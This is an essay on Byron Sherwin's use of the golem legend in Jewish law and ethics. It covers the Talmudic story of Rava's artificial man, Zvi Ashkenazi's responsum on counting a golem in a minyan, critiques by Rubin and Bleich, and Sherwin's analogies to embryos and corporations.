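# Byron L. Sherwin on the Moral and Legal Status of Artificial Beings in Jewish Law

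## Sherwin and the Talmudic story of an artificial man

Byron L. Sherwin was an American rabbi and scholar of Jewish philosophy and mysticism who used the Jewish legend of the golem, an artificial man, to ask what human beings may make and how they should treat what they have made. He studied at the Jewish Theological Seminary under the theologian Abraham Joshua Heschel. He taught at the Spertus Institute in Chicago from 1970 and was its dean and vice president from 1984 to 2001, according to *Rabbi Byron Sherwin, Jewish scholar and ethicist at Spertus, dies*, an obituary from Chicago's Jewish United Fund (JUF). He died in May 2015, according to Greg Kofford Books' *Byron L. Sherwin*. He wrote about the golem in a study called *The Golem Legend* (1985), a chapter on the legend's moral implications in *In Partnership with God* (1990), the popular book *Golems Among Us* (2004), and *Golems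 in the Biotech Century* (2007), a short article in the journal *Zygon* that covers much of the same material as the 2004 book.

A golem is an artificial being, usually in human form, that its maker shapes from earth and brings to life with Hebrew letters and divine names. In Sherwin's account, the golem of the classical sources has no human soul and cannot speak or reproduce. He also extends the word to computers, corporations, stem cells and genetically modified corn. In *Letting Loose the Golem on Society's Dilemmas*, The Forward's reviewer considered this a truly original idea, and trusted Sherwin much more on the rabbinic sources than on the science. His broad use of the word involves questions of moral status, meaning what people owe a being for its own sake (not killing it, for instance), and of personhood, the standing of a full person in morals or in law.

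Sherwin divides the legend's history into three stages. From about the third century to the eighteenth, rabbis in the stories make golems to show their mystical skill or to come close to God. These golems are passive and obedient, and seldom last long. From the eighteenth century to the early twentieth, storytellers attach the legend to two sixteenth-century rabbis, Elijah of Helm and later Judah Loew of Prague, and make the golem a servant or a defender of the Jews. This golem is very strong and can run amok, though its maker can always undo it. Since about the middle of the twentieth century, mostly non-Jewish writers and film-makers have told of a golem that overpowers its maker. Sherwin thinks this golem resembles the creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* more than anything in Jewish literature, and he takes his ethics from the first two stages.

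The oldest text in the first stage is a few lines in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and narrative. Halakhah, Jewish religious law, consists of rules about what a person must, may or may not do. A later rabbi can apply a rule to a new case in a responsum, a written answer to a legal question. A narrative, by contrast, describes what somebody did. Before a rabbi can use it in a legal argument, he has to decide whether the character acted rightly and which details of the case mattered.

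### The text of Sanhedrin 65b

The story appears on page 65b of the tractate Sanhedrin, in a discussion of forbidden magic. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, first claims that the righteous could create a world if they wished. As proof, he cites Isaiah 59:2, a verse about sins that separate people from God. In the medieval commentator Rashi's reading, which Bleich (1998) sets out in *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature*, sin is the barrier between human beings and God, so people with no sin at all would have no barrier and could do what God does.

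Rava then creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man and gets no answer, so he tells him, in the translation in The Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), "You were created by one of our colleagues. Return to your dust!" The story of the man ends there, and the next lines concern two other rabbis, Hanina and Oshaya, who spent every Sabbath eve studying the *Book of Creation* (*Sefer Yetzirah*). That is the title of an early mystical work from which later writers derived the method for making golems. A calf, one-third grown, came into being for the two rabbis, and they ate it.

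Charles Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University whose essay *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* (2013) is a long critique of Sherwin, counts twenty-three Aramaic words in the story of the man. "Golem" is not one of them. The text has *Rava bara gavra*, "Rava created a man". English readers can easily miss this because translators tend to add to the text. *The Golem*, a collection of sources on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, has the Aramaic next to an English version in which Rava creates "a man, a golem". In Sefaria's *Robot*, he also does so "using forces of sanctity". The Aramaic includes nothing about how or why Rava made the man, or why Zeira gave his command.

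### Permission to make life

Sherwin concludes from these lines that making new life is permitted. He argues that in the classical Jewish sources it is neither unnatural nor immoral, and is not "playing God". He counts both Rava's man and the calf as examples of permitted magic or technology.

For the calf he has a legal text behind him. Two pages later, at Sanhedrin 67b in the *Babylonian Talmud*, a rabbi named Abaye sorts magical acts into three classes. Real magic carries the death penalty. Creating an illusion carries no penalty, but the law still forbids it. The last class is "entirely permitted", and Abaye's example is the calf of Hanina and Oshaya. So the calf has passed out of narrative and into a rule. Rava's man has not: Abaye does not mention him. It is reasonable to reason from the calf to the man, since the two stories sit side by side on 65b, but the step is an inference. (Sherwin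 also reports that, according to the Talmud, the two rabbis made the calf because they were too poor to buy food for the Sabbath, and he compares it with modified crops for hungry countries. Neither 65b nor 67b gives that motive.)

Sherwin relies heavily on two later authorities. One is Menahem ha-Meiri, a fourteenth-century commentator on the Talmud. He wrote about this passage that a person who knew how to produce creatures without natural procreation would be free to do so because, in Sherwin's translation, "anything natural is permitted and not forbidden". This permission depends on the technique being natural, and a laboratory method meets that condition more clearly than letter magic does.

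Sherwin takes his theology from Judah Loew, who held that everything God created needs completion and repair, and that when people bring about things not previously found in nature, it is as if those things had "entered the world to be created". Sherwin connects this to a phrase in Genesis 2:3 that he reads as "created to be made", meaning that God stopped before the work was finished and left the rest to human beings. People who improve on nature therefore imitate God rather than impersonate him. Sherwin contrasts this view with *Frankenstein*, subtitled *The Modern Prometheus*, whose hero takes a power he has no right to.

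Jewish tradition also contains the opposite view. Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish commentator, wrote on the ban on crossbreeding in Leviticus 19:19 that whoever grafts two species together acts as if God had left the world incomplete and wanted help with it. The passage, included in Sefaria's *Perspectives on Playing God (Creating)*, reads almost like a reply to Loew, who lived three centuries later. Bleich, an Orthodox legal scholar much stricter in method than Sherwin, takes the objection seriously but reaches a conclusion close to Sherwin's. He limits Nahmanides' reasoning to the mixtures that the Torah expressly forbids, since otherwise it would rule out bacteria that make insulin. He adds that the Talmud tells of the calf without censure, and concludes that asexual reproduction, at least of animals, is morally innocuous.

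Rava may not have made a man at all. The medieval commentator Rabbenu Hananel called Rava's man a "deception of the eyes", as quoted in a reader's comment on *They Created a Calf Through the Book of Creation*, a question-and-answer page by Rabbi Michael Abraham. Another medieval commentary, the *Yad Ramah*, rejects this reading. Abraham thinks such passages could be metaphorical. If Hananel was right, the story is no precedent for making life, and Rava's trick seems to be forbidden under Abaye's classification.

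### Rubin's objections

Rubin calls Sherwin's view that Jewish thought leaves room for human creativity "by no means unorthodox" and finds similar sentiments in Rabbi Jonathan Sacks, but he objects to how Sherwin uses the golem. He often cannot tell whether Sherwin draws his conclusions from the legend or reads the legend in light of conclusions he already holds. Rubin says that Sherwin treats the useful golem of twentieth-century fiction as the standard one and then picks the few pieces that resemble it from some 1,500 years of older material.

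The older golem is nearly always useless. Rubin relies on Moshe Idel, the historian of Jewish mysticism whose 1990 survey found no substantial practical use of the golem in the overwhelming majority of the sources he was discussing. Rava makes his man for no stated reason, and Zeira gets rid of him just as casually. The calf is an exception, as Rubin admits, but later writers on the golem took little interest in it. He concludes that making a golem was in most cases an act of piety and of esoteric learning, study "for its own sake", and that people who measure knowledge by its usefulness will misread it. Sherwin can hardly object to the facts, because the golems in his own first stage have no practical purpose beyond showing their makers' skill. The two men disagree about which stage should guide anyone now, but Rubin is plainly right about the story of Rava's man, since nobody in it wants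 the man for anything.

In the legend, only a scholar of exceptional piety can make a golem. Rava's claim was about the righteous, and it followed a lament by Rabbi Akiva that sin keeps the spirit of purity away from people. Rubin thinks that Sherwin replaces the scholar's lifelong discipline with attitudes that are far easier to acquire, such as gratitude, humility and remembering where one's creative power comes from. Sherwin does not propose that genetic engineers study Talmud before they start work, so the people who make his modern golems will have the old kind of wisdom only by chance.

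The golem's muteness matters to Rubin for a related reason. Sherwin speaks of human beings completing creation, yet the golem is an incomplete man, which even the best of men could not finish. Either Rava was less than perfectly righteous, or the righteous can do less than he claimed. Bleich gives the text of a rare version, from an anonymous mystical treatise, in which the golem speaks and objects to its own making. The prophet Jeremiah and his son study for three years and produce a man with the words "God is truth" on his forehead and a knife in his hand. The man scrapes off the first letter of *emet*, "truth", which leaves *met*, "dead". He warns them that people will now say there is no God in the world but Jeremiah. Jeremiah takes the man apart and decides that one should study these matters to know the Creator's power, but not put them into practice. The story strongly supports Rubin's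 position, though Bleich remarks that the worry does not appear in authoritative legal sources.

Rubin's most exact objection concerns a proof text. Sherwin repeatedly calls human beings God's "partners in the work of creation", a phrase from another Talmudic tractate, Shabbat 10a. Rubin points out that the passage is about a judge who gives an absolutely true judgment and who, even if he sits for only an hour, counts as if he had become God's partner in creation. The text says "as if", and the judge earns the comparison by his discernment, not by making anything. Sherwin thus uses a remark in praise of honest courts to justify technology. Rubin also cites a midrash, a rabbinic commentary on Genesis, in which Rabbi Simeon ben Yochai observes that visitors to a king's palace may wish the pillars were taller, but no one wishes for three eyes or three feet.

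Rubin thinks this leaves Sherwin closer than he would like to the transhumanists he attacks, who want to redesign human beings by technical means. Without the references to God, nearly any transhumanist could endorse the quotations from Loew. Loew, however, meant creativity within a moral order and under divine law. Because Sherwin wants a general audience, he builds on the legend more than on the law, and he ends up serving the purposes of health and comfort.

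In the *Zygon* article, Sherwin insists that a maker needs wisdom as well as skill, and he notes that in one spelling the Hebrew letters of "golem" have the same numerical value, 73, as those of *hokhmah*, "wisdom". Part of that wisdom is knowing when to stop. He would not permit bioengineering for weapons of mass destruction, and he says that nobody should create a being that cannot be controlled. He sees an advantage in the golem's inability to reproduce, since it keeps golems from multiplying out of control. In *Golems Among Us*, as Rubin reports, Sherwin compares the maker who knows when to stop with God, who rested on the seventh day. He also lists signs that it is time to stop, such as creations that threaten to destroy their makers or inventions that have become our masters. Rubin finds this hard to dispute but would prefer that makers stop somewhat earlier.

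That objection seems fair. Sherwin's requirement of wisdom does limit what he permits, but he gives no test for wisdom that a laboratory could routinely apply. The older tradition did have a test, which was whether the maker obeyed the law. The point about the judge is less damaging because it removes only one proof text, and the 2007 article reaches the same conclusion without it. Bleich bases the idea of partnership on a different source, a Talmudic saying that every person has three partners in his making: his father, his mother and God.

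### What the story can establish about status

The argument so far concerns whether Rava was permitted to make a man. Even if every step of Sherwin's case for permission holds, it does not settle the status of the thing made or what anyone owed the man afterwards. Jewish law also permits people to have children, and no one infers from this that children are disposable.

The story's only evidence about the man's status is that Rabbi Zeira unmade him and nobody in the text objects. Zeira's reason is unclear. One explanation is an origin criterion, on which a being's status depends on how it came to be. Zeira would then have returned the man to dust because a colleague had made him. The other is a capacity criterion, on which status depends on what a being has or can do, and this man could not speak. Bleich points out that Zeira could not have concluded from silence alone that the man was artificial,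 because a human being may also be mute, so he must have known it before he spoke.

Bleich prefers the explanation from capacity, which he takes from Maharsha (Samuel Eidels), a commentator of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Maharsha called speech the "power of the soul". On this reading, Rava could not make a soul, so his man could not speak, and Rabbi Zeira destroyed him for that reason. Bleich infers that Zeira would have left the man alone if Rava had made him with a soul. This would matter a great deal for any artificial being that can talk. But the inference depends on Maharsha's comment, written more than a thousand years after the story. The Talmud's own lines do not mention a soul and fit the explanation from origin just as well. The Talmud has no story about an artificial man who answered Rabbi Zeira, which would be needed to decide between the two explanations.

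The neighbouring story of the calf is also difficult to use as legal precedent. In *Making Meat*, an essay from the Jewish Theological Seminary, a rabbi who wrote a responsum on laboratory-grown meat calls the calf a "tantalizing precedent". Later rabbis had argued that such miracle meat could count as neither meat nor dairy under the dietary laws. He still says that the story won't prove the point for anyone concerned with the legal considerations. The calf is a stronger case than the artificial man, since Abaye at least ruled on it.

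Zeira's command to Rava's man can serve as a counterexample to the claim that, in Jewish tradition, a human shape is always enough to protect a being from destruction. The story cannot supply a rule for a being that differs from Rava's man in some important way, such as one that can talk or was grown from human cells. Even the counterexample depends on a premise from outside the text, that a rabbi of Zeira's standing would not have committed murder. Zvi Ashkenazi relied on that premise when he used the story in a legal ruling.

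## Zvi Ashkenazi's ruling on counting a golem for prayer

Zvi Ashkenazi (1656–1718), a rabbi in Amsterdam whom later writers often call Hakham Tsevi, considered whether a golem could be counted in a minyan, the quorum of ten required for certain public prayers, and ruled that it could not. The ruling is one paragraph, number 93 in a volume of responsa that Solomon Proops printed in Amsterdam in 1712, according to Kestenbaum's auction catalogue entry *Shailoth U’Teshuvoth* (2019). Stuart Halpern, in Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025), credits Ashkenazi with bringing the golem into Jewish law. Sherwin uses the ruling in his *Zygon* article and, as The Forward mentions, also in the 2004 book.

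Yosie Levine's biography, *Hakham Tsevi Ashkenazi and the Battlegrounds of the Early Modern Rabbinate* (2024), discusses Ashkenazi in the context of the trading ports where he spent most of his life. Yolkut's review, *Hakham Tsevi Ashkenzi* (2025), describes cities with busy printers and a fast network for exchanging responsa, where Jews of central European and of Spanish and Portuguese tradition lived side by side. Ashkenazi's parents were refugees from Vilna, but he grew up in the Ottoman Empire and took the Sephardi title *hakham*, "sage". He departed from ancestral custom more readily than other rabbis of his background. He liked odd cases, and also considered whether a chicken could live without a heart. Naor (2026), in *Book Review*, reports that Levine's last chapter follows rulings that once seemed outlandish, including the one on the golem, into the twenty-first century.

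According to Halpern, Levine also connects the question with the period's fascination with mechanical devices. That may be part of the background, but Ashkenazi mentions no machines. His stated reason for raising the question is that people had testified that his ancestor Elijah of Chelm (the Elijah of Helm of Sherwin's history) made such a man. He adds no details. Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, tells a more dramatic version, in which the golem kept growing until Elijah, afraid that it would destroy the universe, pulled the name of God from its forehead. The golem scarred Elijah's face before it crumbled to dust. A 2023 essay in the Jewish journal Sapir wrongly places this story in Ashkenazi's responsum.

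Many writers call Elijah Ashkenazi's grandfather, which is one meaning of the Hebrew word *zekeni*. This is very unlikely, since Elijah died in 1583, more than seventy years before Ashkenazi was born. *Golems, forgeries and images of disrobed women in rabbinic literature* (2010), a blog post, quotes a line from Emden's memoir that puts several generations between the two men.

### The argument from usefulness

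Ashkenazi asks whether a man formed by means of the *Book of Creation*, like the one Rava made, would complete the ten needed for Kaddish and Kedushah, two prayers that proclaim God's holiness. He does not use the word "golem". He begins with "I wondered" and names no questioner.

Leviticus 22:32, where God says "I shall be sanctified within the children of Israel", is the argument against counting the golem. Jewish law connects the need for a quorum with this verse, and a man made from earth does not obviously belong to the children of Israel. Ashkenazi cites the verse but does not say what disqualifies the golem. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Minyans?*, Sefaria's English version of the responsum, adds in brackets that the golem was not at Mount Sinai, a reason that does not appear in the Hebrew.

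As an argument for counting a golem, Ashkenazi cites Sanhedrin 19b, which teaches that Scripture treats a person who raises an orphan at home as the child's parent. The proof is 2 Samuel 21:8, which mentions five sons of Michal. The Talmud explains that her sister Merav bore them and Michal raised them. Ashkenazi introduces this teaching with a phrase that rabbis use for settled law. He then argues that the handiwork of the righteous is their offspring, so a man made by a righteous Jew would also belong to Israel. Bleich finds this step astonishing. Its apparent source is a midrash on the "good deeds" of the righteous, a phrase Ashkenazi changed to cover things they make with their hands.

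Ashkenazi bases his ruling on the story of Rabbi Zeira, who told the man Rava had created to return to his dust and thus, Ashkenazi writes, killed him. Ashkenazi reasons that if the man could have counted as one of the ten needed for communal prayer, he would have had a use, and Zeira would not have removed him from the world. Since Zeira did, the man could not have counted.

In an aside on Genesis 9:6, Ashkenazi explains why whether Zeira should have killed Rava's man could depend on the man's usefulness. English Bibles usually render the verse as "Whoever sheds the blood of man, by man shall his blood be shed". The Hebrew has no comma, and the words for "of man, by man" can also mean "of a man within a man". The Talmud, at Sanhedrin 57b, takes this to be a fetus in its mother's womb. Ashkenazi infers that killing is bloodshed only if the victim was formed inside a human being. Rava's man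 was not, so Zeira shed no blood in the legal sense. Ashkenazi adds that Zeira should still have let the man exist if the man had a use.

The aside is therefore a concession and does not decide the case. Ashkenazi even presupposes that a being could fall outside the law of bloodshed and still count for prayer. Otherwise he could have stopped at Genesis 9:6 without discussing usefulness. The argument from usefulness requires only that Zeira acted lawfully, whatever the legal basis, so it does not depend on whether the golem was formed in a womb.

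Popular accounts combine the two arguments. In Halpern's version, Ashkenazi concludes that the creature was never fully human because nobody considered Zeira a murderer. Halpern also quotes Levine's summary, that an artificial life form is not a human life "unless and until it issues from a human womb". Rabbi Gil Student, in The Jewish Link's *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (2025), says Ashkenazi inferred from the killing that a golem is not truly alive (Student also says Zeira made the golem himself). Ashkenazi wrote neither of these things. His remark about the womb concerns liability for bloodshed, and he cautions that the verse has other interpretations.

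### Sherwin's reading and the rabbis behind it

In Anglo-American law, a natural person is a human being, and an artificial person is an entity, such as a corporation, that the law treats as a person. Sherwin reads the responsum as Ashkenazi's inquiry into whether an artificial person can have the legal status of a natural person. He takes Ashkenazi's answer to be no, and applies it to corporations. He says he bases this reading on later discussions by Emden, by two Hasidic masters, Gershon Hanokh Leiner of Radzyn and Zadok ha-Kohen of Lublin, "and others", but he reports only Leiner's view. Bleich summarises the views of all three named writers, which differ considerably.

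Emden thought his father's question unnecessary. He saw no reason why a golem that could hear and understand should be unable to speak, so he assumed that Rava's mute man was also deaf. A deaf-mute does not count in a minyan anyway. Bais HaVaad, a centre for the study of Jewish law, gives a broader version of the argument, that a golem cannot rank above a deaf-mute, an insane person or a minor, none of whom counts. Emden also cited an earlier kabbalist, Abraham Azulai, for the view that a golem has only an animal's vitality and is an animal in human form, which anyone may destroy without sin.

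Leiner rejected the aside about Genesis 9:6. Adam had no human mother, so on Ashkenazi's principle anyone could have murdered him with impunity, which Leiner considered absurd. Bleich reads both Leiner and Maharsha, who connected speech with the soul, as holding that a golem is human only if it can speak. Sherwin describes Leiner's position more generously, saying that a golem has the potential to become a human person in every respect. The two reports are consistent if a golem must acquire speech to become human. Elsewhere in the article, Sherwin cites an early rabbinic tradition that Adam himself was a golem before he became a man, which provides a precedent for such a change.

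Zadok held the most favourable view of the golem, in an argument that he said had come to him in a dream. He thought that golems keep growing, and that Hanina and Oshaya made their calf only on the eve of the Sabbath because after a week it would have been far too large. In his view, Rava must have had some purpose for his man that the Talmud does not record, and Zeira destroyed the man for fear of the havoc that further growth would bring, so the destruction proves nothing about whether the man was human. Zadok accepted Ashkenazi's discarded argument that the maker's righteousness makes the golem a Jew. He also believed that a golem has reason, since it comes into being as a mature man. He thought deaf-mutes lacked legal capacity because they could not develop their minds through conversation, a problem that a being created as an adult does not have. Yet he denied that a golem has a soul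 that God will reward or punish after death, and he thought that God's commandments to the children of Israel do not apply to it. Bleich classes this as the view that a golem is human in every sense, although a Jew would ordinarily be bound by the commandments.

Joseph Rosen, whom Bleich also cites, took the opposite extreme and held that a creature made with the *Book of Creation* has no legal existence. Bleich observes that, if Rosen meant this literally, a person would be allowed to cut a golem's hair on the Sabbath, when Jewish law forbids cutting the hair of a living being.

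Of the three rabbis Sherwin names, only Emden supports the conclusion he draws from Ashkenazi. Leiner would make an exception for a golem that speaks, and Zadok denied the conclusion altogether. All three still help Sherwin in another way, because they discuss what a golem is and not merely whether it can complete a quorum. Sherwin also has good reason to call the denial of human status the dominant view. *Golem Mythical Creature or Historical Fact*, an article from the Hasidic organisation Chabad, similarly describes a consensus that men made by men are "subhuman at best" because only God can put a soul in a body.

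### Prayer, Jewishness and personhood

The ruling is weak evidence for Sherwin's reading, because traditional law also excludes many people from a minyan who are clearly persons. Only adult Jewish men count, yet nobody concludes that killing women, children or non-Jews is permissible. Emden's own comparison cases are all human beings.

The same point appears in a Talmudic story about Rabbi Eliezer, who freed his slave to complete a quorum. Freeing the man changed his legal standing but not his humanity. Judah Leib Katz, a rabbi whose letter Bleich cites, asked why Eliezer had not simply made a golem, and inferred that a golem would not have counted. Hayyim Joseph David Azulai, a descendant of the kabbalist, was unconvinced. He replied that making a golem takes long preparation and that Eliezer may have held back out of piety.

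Bleich concludes that Ashkenazi was asking whether a golem is a Jew, and that he took its humanity for granted, at least while he set out the problem. Bleich finds it unclear whether he still did so at the end. Another rabbi, Hayyim Eleazar Shapira, took Ashkenazi to regard the golem as human, and inferred that an animal slaughtered by a properly supervised golem would be fit to eat. Since a later authority could read the responsum this way, it is hard to treat it as a plain denial of personhood.

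The rule about orphans, which Sherwin does not mention, is the part of the text that best supports him. It is close to a legal fiction, since it treats a woman as the mother of children she did not bear. Ashkenazi considered whether a similar fiction could bring a manufactured man into the people of Israel, which resembles the way a statute makes a corporation a person. But the fiction would have made the golem somebody's child, and therefore a Jew, without turning an object into a person.

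The aside on bloodshed bears more directly on moral status. If destroying a golem is not bloodshed, the golem lacks the most basic protection that a human being has. Sherwin's claim that Ashkenazi would deny a golem the protections of a natural person depends on this aside, which is also the part of the responsum with the most legal problems. Bleich points out that the Talmud uses the phrase "a man within a man" to extend the prohibition to the fetus, so that the verse means "even a man within a man". That reading does not restrict the prohibition to people who were once in a womb. He adds that God gave the verse to Noah as part of the small code that Jewish law applies to all humanity, whereas the ban on murder for Jews rests on other verses. Any restriction would then apply only to non-Jews, and Zeira was a Jew.

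### If Zeira had another reason

Ashkenazi's ruling on prayer depends on the assumption that Zeira would have spared the artificial man if he had been useful. Zadok rejected this assumption, as Hayyim Joseph David Azulai had long before him. Azulai thought Zeira would have been entirely justified in destroying the man if he feared havoc. A dangerous golem could count in a minyan and still have to be destroyed, just as Elijah of Chelm destroyed his own.

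In that case Ashkenazi has no argument against counting, and his earlier argument in favour, from the orphan and the works of the righteous, is unanswered. Bleich notices that Emden's explanation has much the same effect. If Rava's man failed to qualify because he was a deaf-mute, his fate doesn't show whether a golem that can hear and speak would count. Emden meant to make his father's conclusion more obvious, but his explanation limits it to deaf-mute golems. Leviticus 22:32 remains, but Ashkenazi evidently did not think the verse sufficient by itself.

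Student objects more broadly that the reasoning is "hardly rigorous", because every argument in the responsum comes from narrative or homiletic passages that nobody has to take literally. The arguments from the orphan, the offspring of the righteous and Zeira's command do all rest on such passages. Later authorities nevertheless included the conclusion in practical law. The *Mishnah Berurah*, a standard commentary on the laws of daily life, refers to it when discussing the minyan. They may have accepted the ruling because the result seemed right to them, whatever the proof. Student himself says that of course a golem cannot count.

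### Origin or capacity

Ashkenazi infers that Rava's man did not count for prayer but never says why, so his ruling can be explained in the same two ways as Zeira's command. The man may have been excluded because he had no Israelite parent, or because he lacked speech, hearing or a soul.

Later rabbis, including Emden, mostly explained the ruling by the golem's capacities. Judah Asad, a nineteenth-century authority, connected it with a dispute over whether a man who has fallen asleep still counts in a minyan. Some held that he does not, because the soul leaves the body during sleep. By that reasoning a golem, which has no soul, could never count, and Ashkenazi would have had no question to consider. Asad concluded that Ashkenazi must have sided with those who count the sleeper. Thinkers other than rabbis also reasoned from capacity. LaGrandeur (2014) studied the standards that medieval and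 Renaissance thinkers applied to golems and other artificial humans, and finds that definitions of personhood generally followed Aristotle, whose main purpose in defining it was to determine who deserved to be a slave.

Ashkenazi's aside on Genesis 9:6 makes origin relevant, and Jewish law gives origin weight elsewhere. Bleich repeats a question attributed to the Talmudist Hayyim Soloveitchik, whether a horse is a horse because of its characteristics or because its mother was a horse. Soloveitchik chose the mother. His answer fits the law, under which the young of a kosher animal is kosher even if it looks like a pig. But this only makes human parentage enough for being human. Ashkenazi's aside makes the much stronger claim that a human womb is necessary for protection from bloodshed, and Leiner's example of Adam counts only against that claim. Bleich also remarks that if a golem is not human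 because it has no human parents, it should not be an animal either, because it has no animal parents. If so, origin cannot explain why Abraham Azulai and Emden classed the golem as an animal.

Student shows what follows from applying the origin criterion beyond killing. Isaiah Horowitz, a seventeenth-century rabbi, defended Joseph's brothers against the charge of mistreating animals and girls by supposing that both had been created through kabbalah and that Joseph did not realise this. Applied generally, this reasoning would leave a manufactured person with no protection against assault. Student finds that hard to believe, and tentatively proposes that a being capable of reason is bound by the basic laws against murder and theft, and that other people may not harm it.

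Bleich suggests a way to reconcile the older authorities with such a view. The rabbis who denied that a golem is human never specifically discussed one with reason, so they might have conceded that a reasoning golem is human. The womb would then matter only for beings without reason. He calls this "possible, but not demonstrable". The suggestion fits Hayyim Joseph David Azulai well, since he argued that golems are not human because no human maker can give them reason, but it fits Ashkenazi less well because his sentence about the womb mentions no faculty.

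## Sherwin's analogies to embryos and corporations

Sherwin applies Ashkenazi's ruling on a man made from earth to embryos and corporations. He broadens the word "golem" to include them, then gives them the legal status that Jewish law gave the golem. This works only if embryos and corporations resemble the rabbis' golem in whatever respect led the rabbis to deny it human status.

Sherwin has different grounds for widening the word in different cases. For embryos he relies on a meaning of the Hebrew word, and for corporations on a definition from English law. For genetic engineering he relies on a resemblance. Jewish mystics combined letters, particularly the four letters of God's name, to make life, and biologists combine G, A, T and C, the letters that stand for the four building blocks of DNA. The Forward's reviewer liked the wide definition, mainly because it shows that people need not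 class every new thing as either human or machine. The reviewer liked the book less, and called it padded and its chapters unconnected essays. (It also had a review in the medical journal The Lancet, by Holstein and Knobel (2004), in *Metaphor, my precious?*)

In *Cooking the Books*, a working paper on the golem in Jewish bioethics, James Redfield (2011) attacks comparisons of this kind. He mainly criticises Paul Wolpe, a bioethicist who told a US presidential commission in 2010 that the letters on the golem's forehead were a "religious genetic code". Wolpe also used the legend of Judah Loew's golem to argue that Judaism looks favourably on synthetic biology. Redfield objects that Wolpe treated a modern folktale as the view of a whole religion and ignored the settings in which Jews had told it.

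Sherwin appears mostly in Redfield's notes, where Redfield is kinder to him and calls him the most admirable of the writers who draw answers about biotechnology from the golem. Sherwin avoids Wolpe's worst mistake. He knows that the popular Prague story owes much to a 1909 book by Yudel Rosenberg, who mixed classical texts with his own inventions. But Sherwin's comparison of God's name with DNA is very close to Wolpe's "genetic code" and no stronger. Only three of the name's four letters are different, and the comparison would have no ethical implications even if all four were.

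### Embryos

In the *Zygon* article, Sherwin argues roughly as follows:

1. In many classical Hebrew texts, "golem" means an embryo.
2. On the dominant view in Jewish law, a golem does not have the status of a human being as long as it remains a golem, so destroying it is not murder.
3. An embryo is therefore not a human person, and destroying it is not murder.

Sherwin directs this at members of the US President's Commission on Bioethics who held that even very early embryos are persons "like us". He thinks it bears directly on abortion and on embryonic stem cell research, in which scientists destroy an embryo a few days old to obtain cells that can grow into many kinds of tissue. Rubin reports that in *Golems Among Us* Sherwin adds that people may create and destroy embryos provided they have "a viable purpose", particularly one that improves the life and health of people who already exist.

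Sherwin prefers that researchers use embryos left over from fertility treatment, with the proper legal releases, rather than embryos farmed for research, though he says this preference does not rule out embryonic stem cell research. He reports that Jewish bioethicists would allow cloning to produce children once it is safe, under strict regulation and for specific reasons, such as curing disease or enabling childless people to have children.

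Sherwin writes of the leftover embryos, in a passage quoted by The Forward, "They are what they are, neither more nor less." He adds that every sperm, egg and embryo, and perhaps every golem, could become a person, but that most never do. His remark is a sensible warning against forcing embryos into a category that does not fit. It does not settle what anyone owes them, since an embryo could be less than a person and still have some claim to protection. Sherwin seems to think embryos do have such a claim, because he asks for a serious purpose before anyone destroys one, which nobody does for discarding an unfertilised egg.

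The first premise is defensible but disputed. The noun "golem" occurs once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139:16, "Your eyes saw my golem". Redfield finds the same root only twice more, once where Elijah rolls up his cloak and once for some kind of wrapping or textile. An ancient Syriac translation of the psalm has "my reward", a very similar word in Hebrew, so the original may not have contained "golem". Moshe Idel accepts "embryo" as one possible meaning, based on medieval interpreters. Gershom Scholem, another historian of Jewish mysticism, rejected that reading.

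Even if Idel is right, "golem" has other meanings, and the legal status does not apply to everything the word describes. In the *Chapters of the Fathers*, an early rabbinic collection of ethical sayings, a golem is an uncultured person who interrupts others and speaks out of turn. Maimonides, the medieval philosopher and jurist, compared such a person to a knife that the smith has cast but not yet sharpened. Killing such a person is still murder. The rabbis who denied that a golem is human were discussing an artificial man like Rava's, and neither the Talmudic story about him nor Ashkenazi's ruling contains the word "golem". The psalm is not a legal text, but it also gives Sherwin little support. Its speaker calls the unformed thing that God saw "my golem", which treats the embryo and the later person as the same individual.

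The rabbinic stories about Adam would better support Sherwin's analogy to embryos. In one that Redfield discusses, God makes Adam as a golem and gives him a soul only after the rest of creation is complete, so that nobody can say Adam helped. A golem in this story is a human body that does not yet have a soul, which could describe both Rava's man and an early embryo. Sherwin would then be using a capacity criterion, and he would have to say when an embryo receives its soul, which the story does not address.

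An embryo also differs from Rava's man in what it can become. Leiner thought that a golem could become fully human, but most of the tradition did not. An embryo in the womb ordinarily does become fully human, and Jewish law gives this potential some weight. In a 2002 article on stem cell research, Bleich reports an argument by Rabbi Isser Yehudah Unterman about why many authorities allow a Jew to break the Sabbath to save a fetus. Unterman thought they did so because of what the fetus may become, and he compared this to the Talmud's reasoning that it is better to break one Sabbath so that a person can keep many. Sherwin's observation that most embryos never become persons does not answer this argument, because it concerns how likely embryos are to become persons, not what people owe to an embryo that could survive.

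### Genesis 9:6 and the embryo in the laboratory

Sherwin's article does not mention Genesis 9:6, the verse from which Ashkenazi inferred that killing is bloodshed only if the victim was formed in a womb. On this reading, a fetus is the clearest example of a being that the verse protects, and a golem lacks protection because, unlike a fetus, it was not formed in a womb. This part of Ashkenazi's ruling therefore cannot extend to abortion. It fits an embryo in a dish better, since that embryo has not developed inside anybody.

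Ashkenazi took his reading from Sanhedrin 57b. Sefaria's *Abortion* quotes the passage, in which Rabbi Yishmael teaches that a descendant of Noah, meaning a non-Jew, is liable to execution even for killing a fetus. The Hebrew text in Sefaria's *Abortion Law and Ethics* also includes a rival interpretation. A teacher from the school of Manasseh attached the words "in man" to the second half of the verse, so that they call for a murderer to be executed by strangling, which he reasoned sheds a person's blood inside the body. If he was right, the verse does not refer to the womb, and it cannot show that a golem, or an embryo in a dish, lacks protection.

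Rabbi Yishmael's rule applies only to non-Jews. Steinsaltz (2017) and the commentator Meiri both note that the law is different for Jews. Meiri, whom Sherwin quotes elsewhere in support of making new life, says that a Jew, unlike a non-Jew, is not liable to execution for killing a fetus (*Meiri on Sanhedrin.57b.1*). The act is still not permissible for Jews. According to Bleich, Maimonides considered it homicide without a death penalty, and other authorities considered it a lesser offence. The page is thus an awkward source for Sherwin. He writes for a general public, and Rabbi Yishmael's rule makes abortion a capital crime for most of his readers, who are not Jews.

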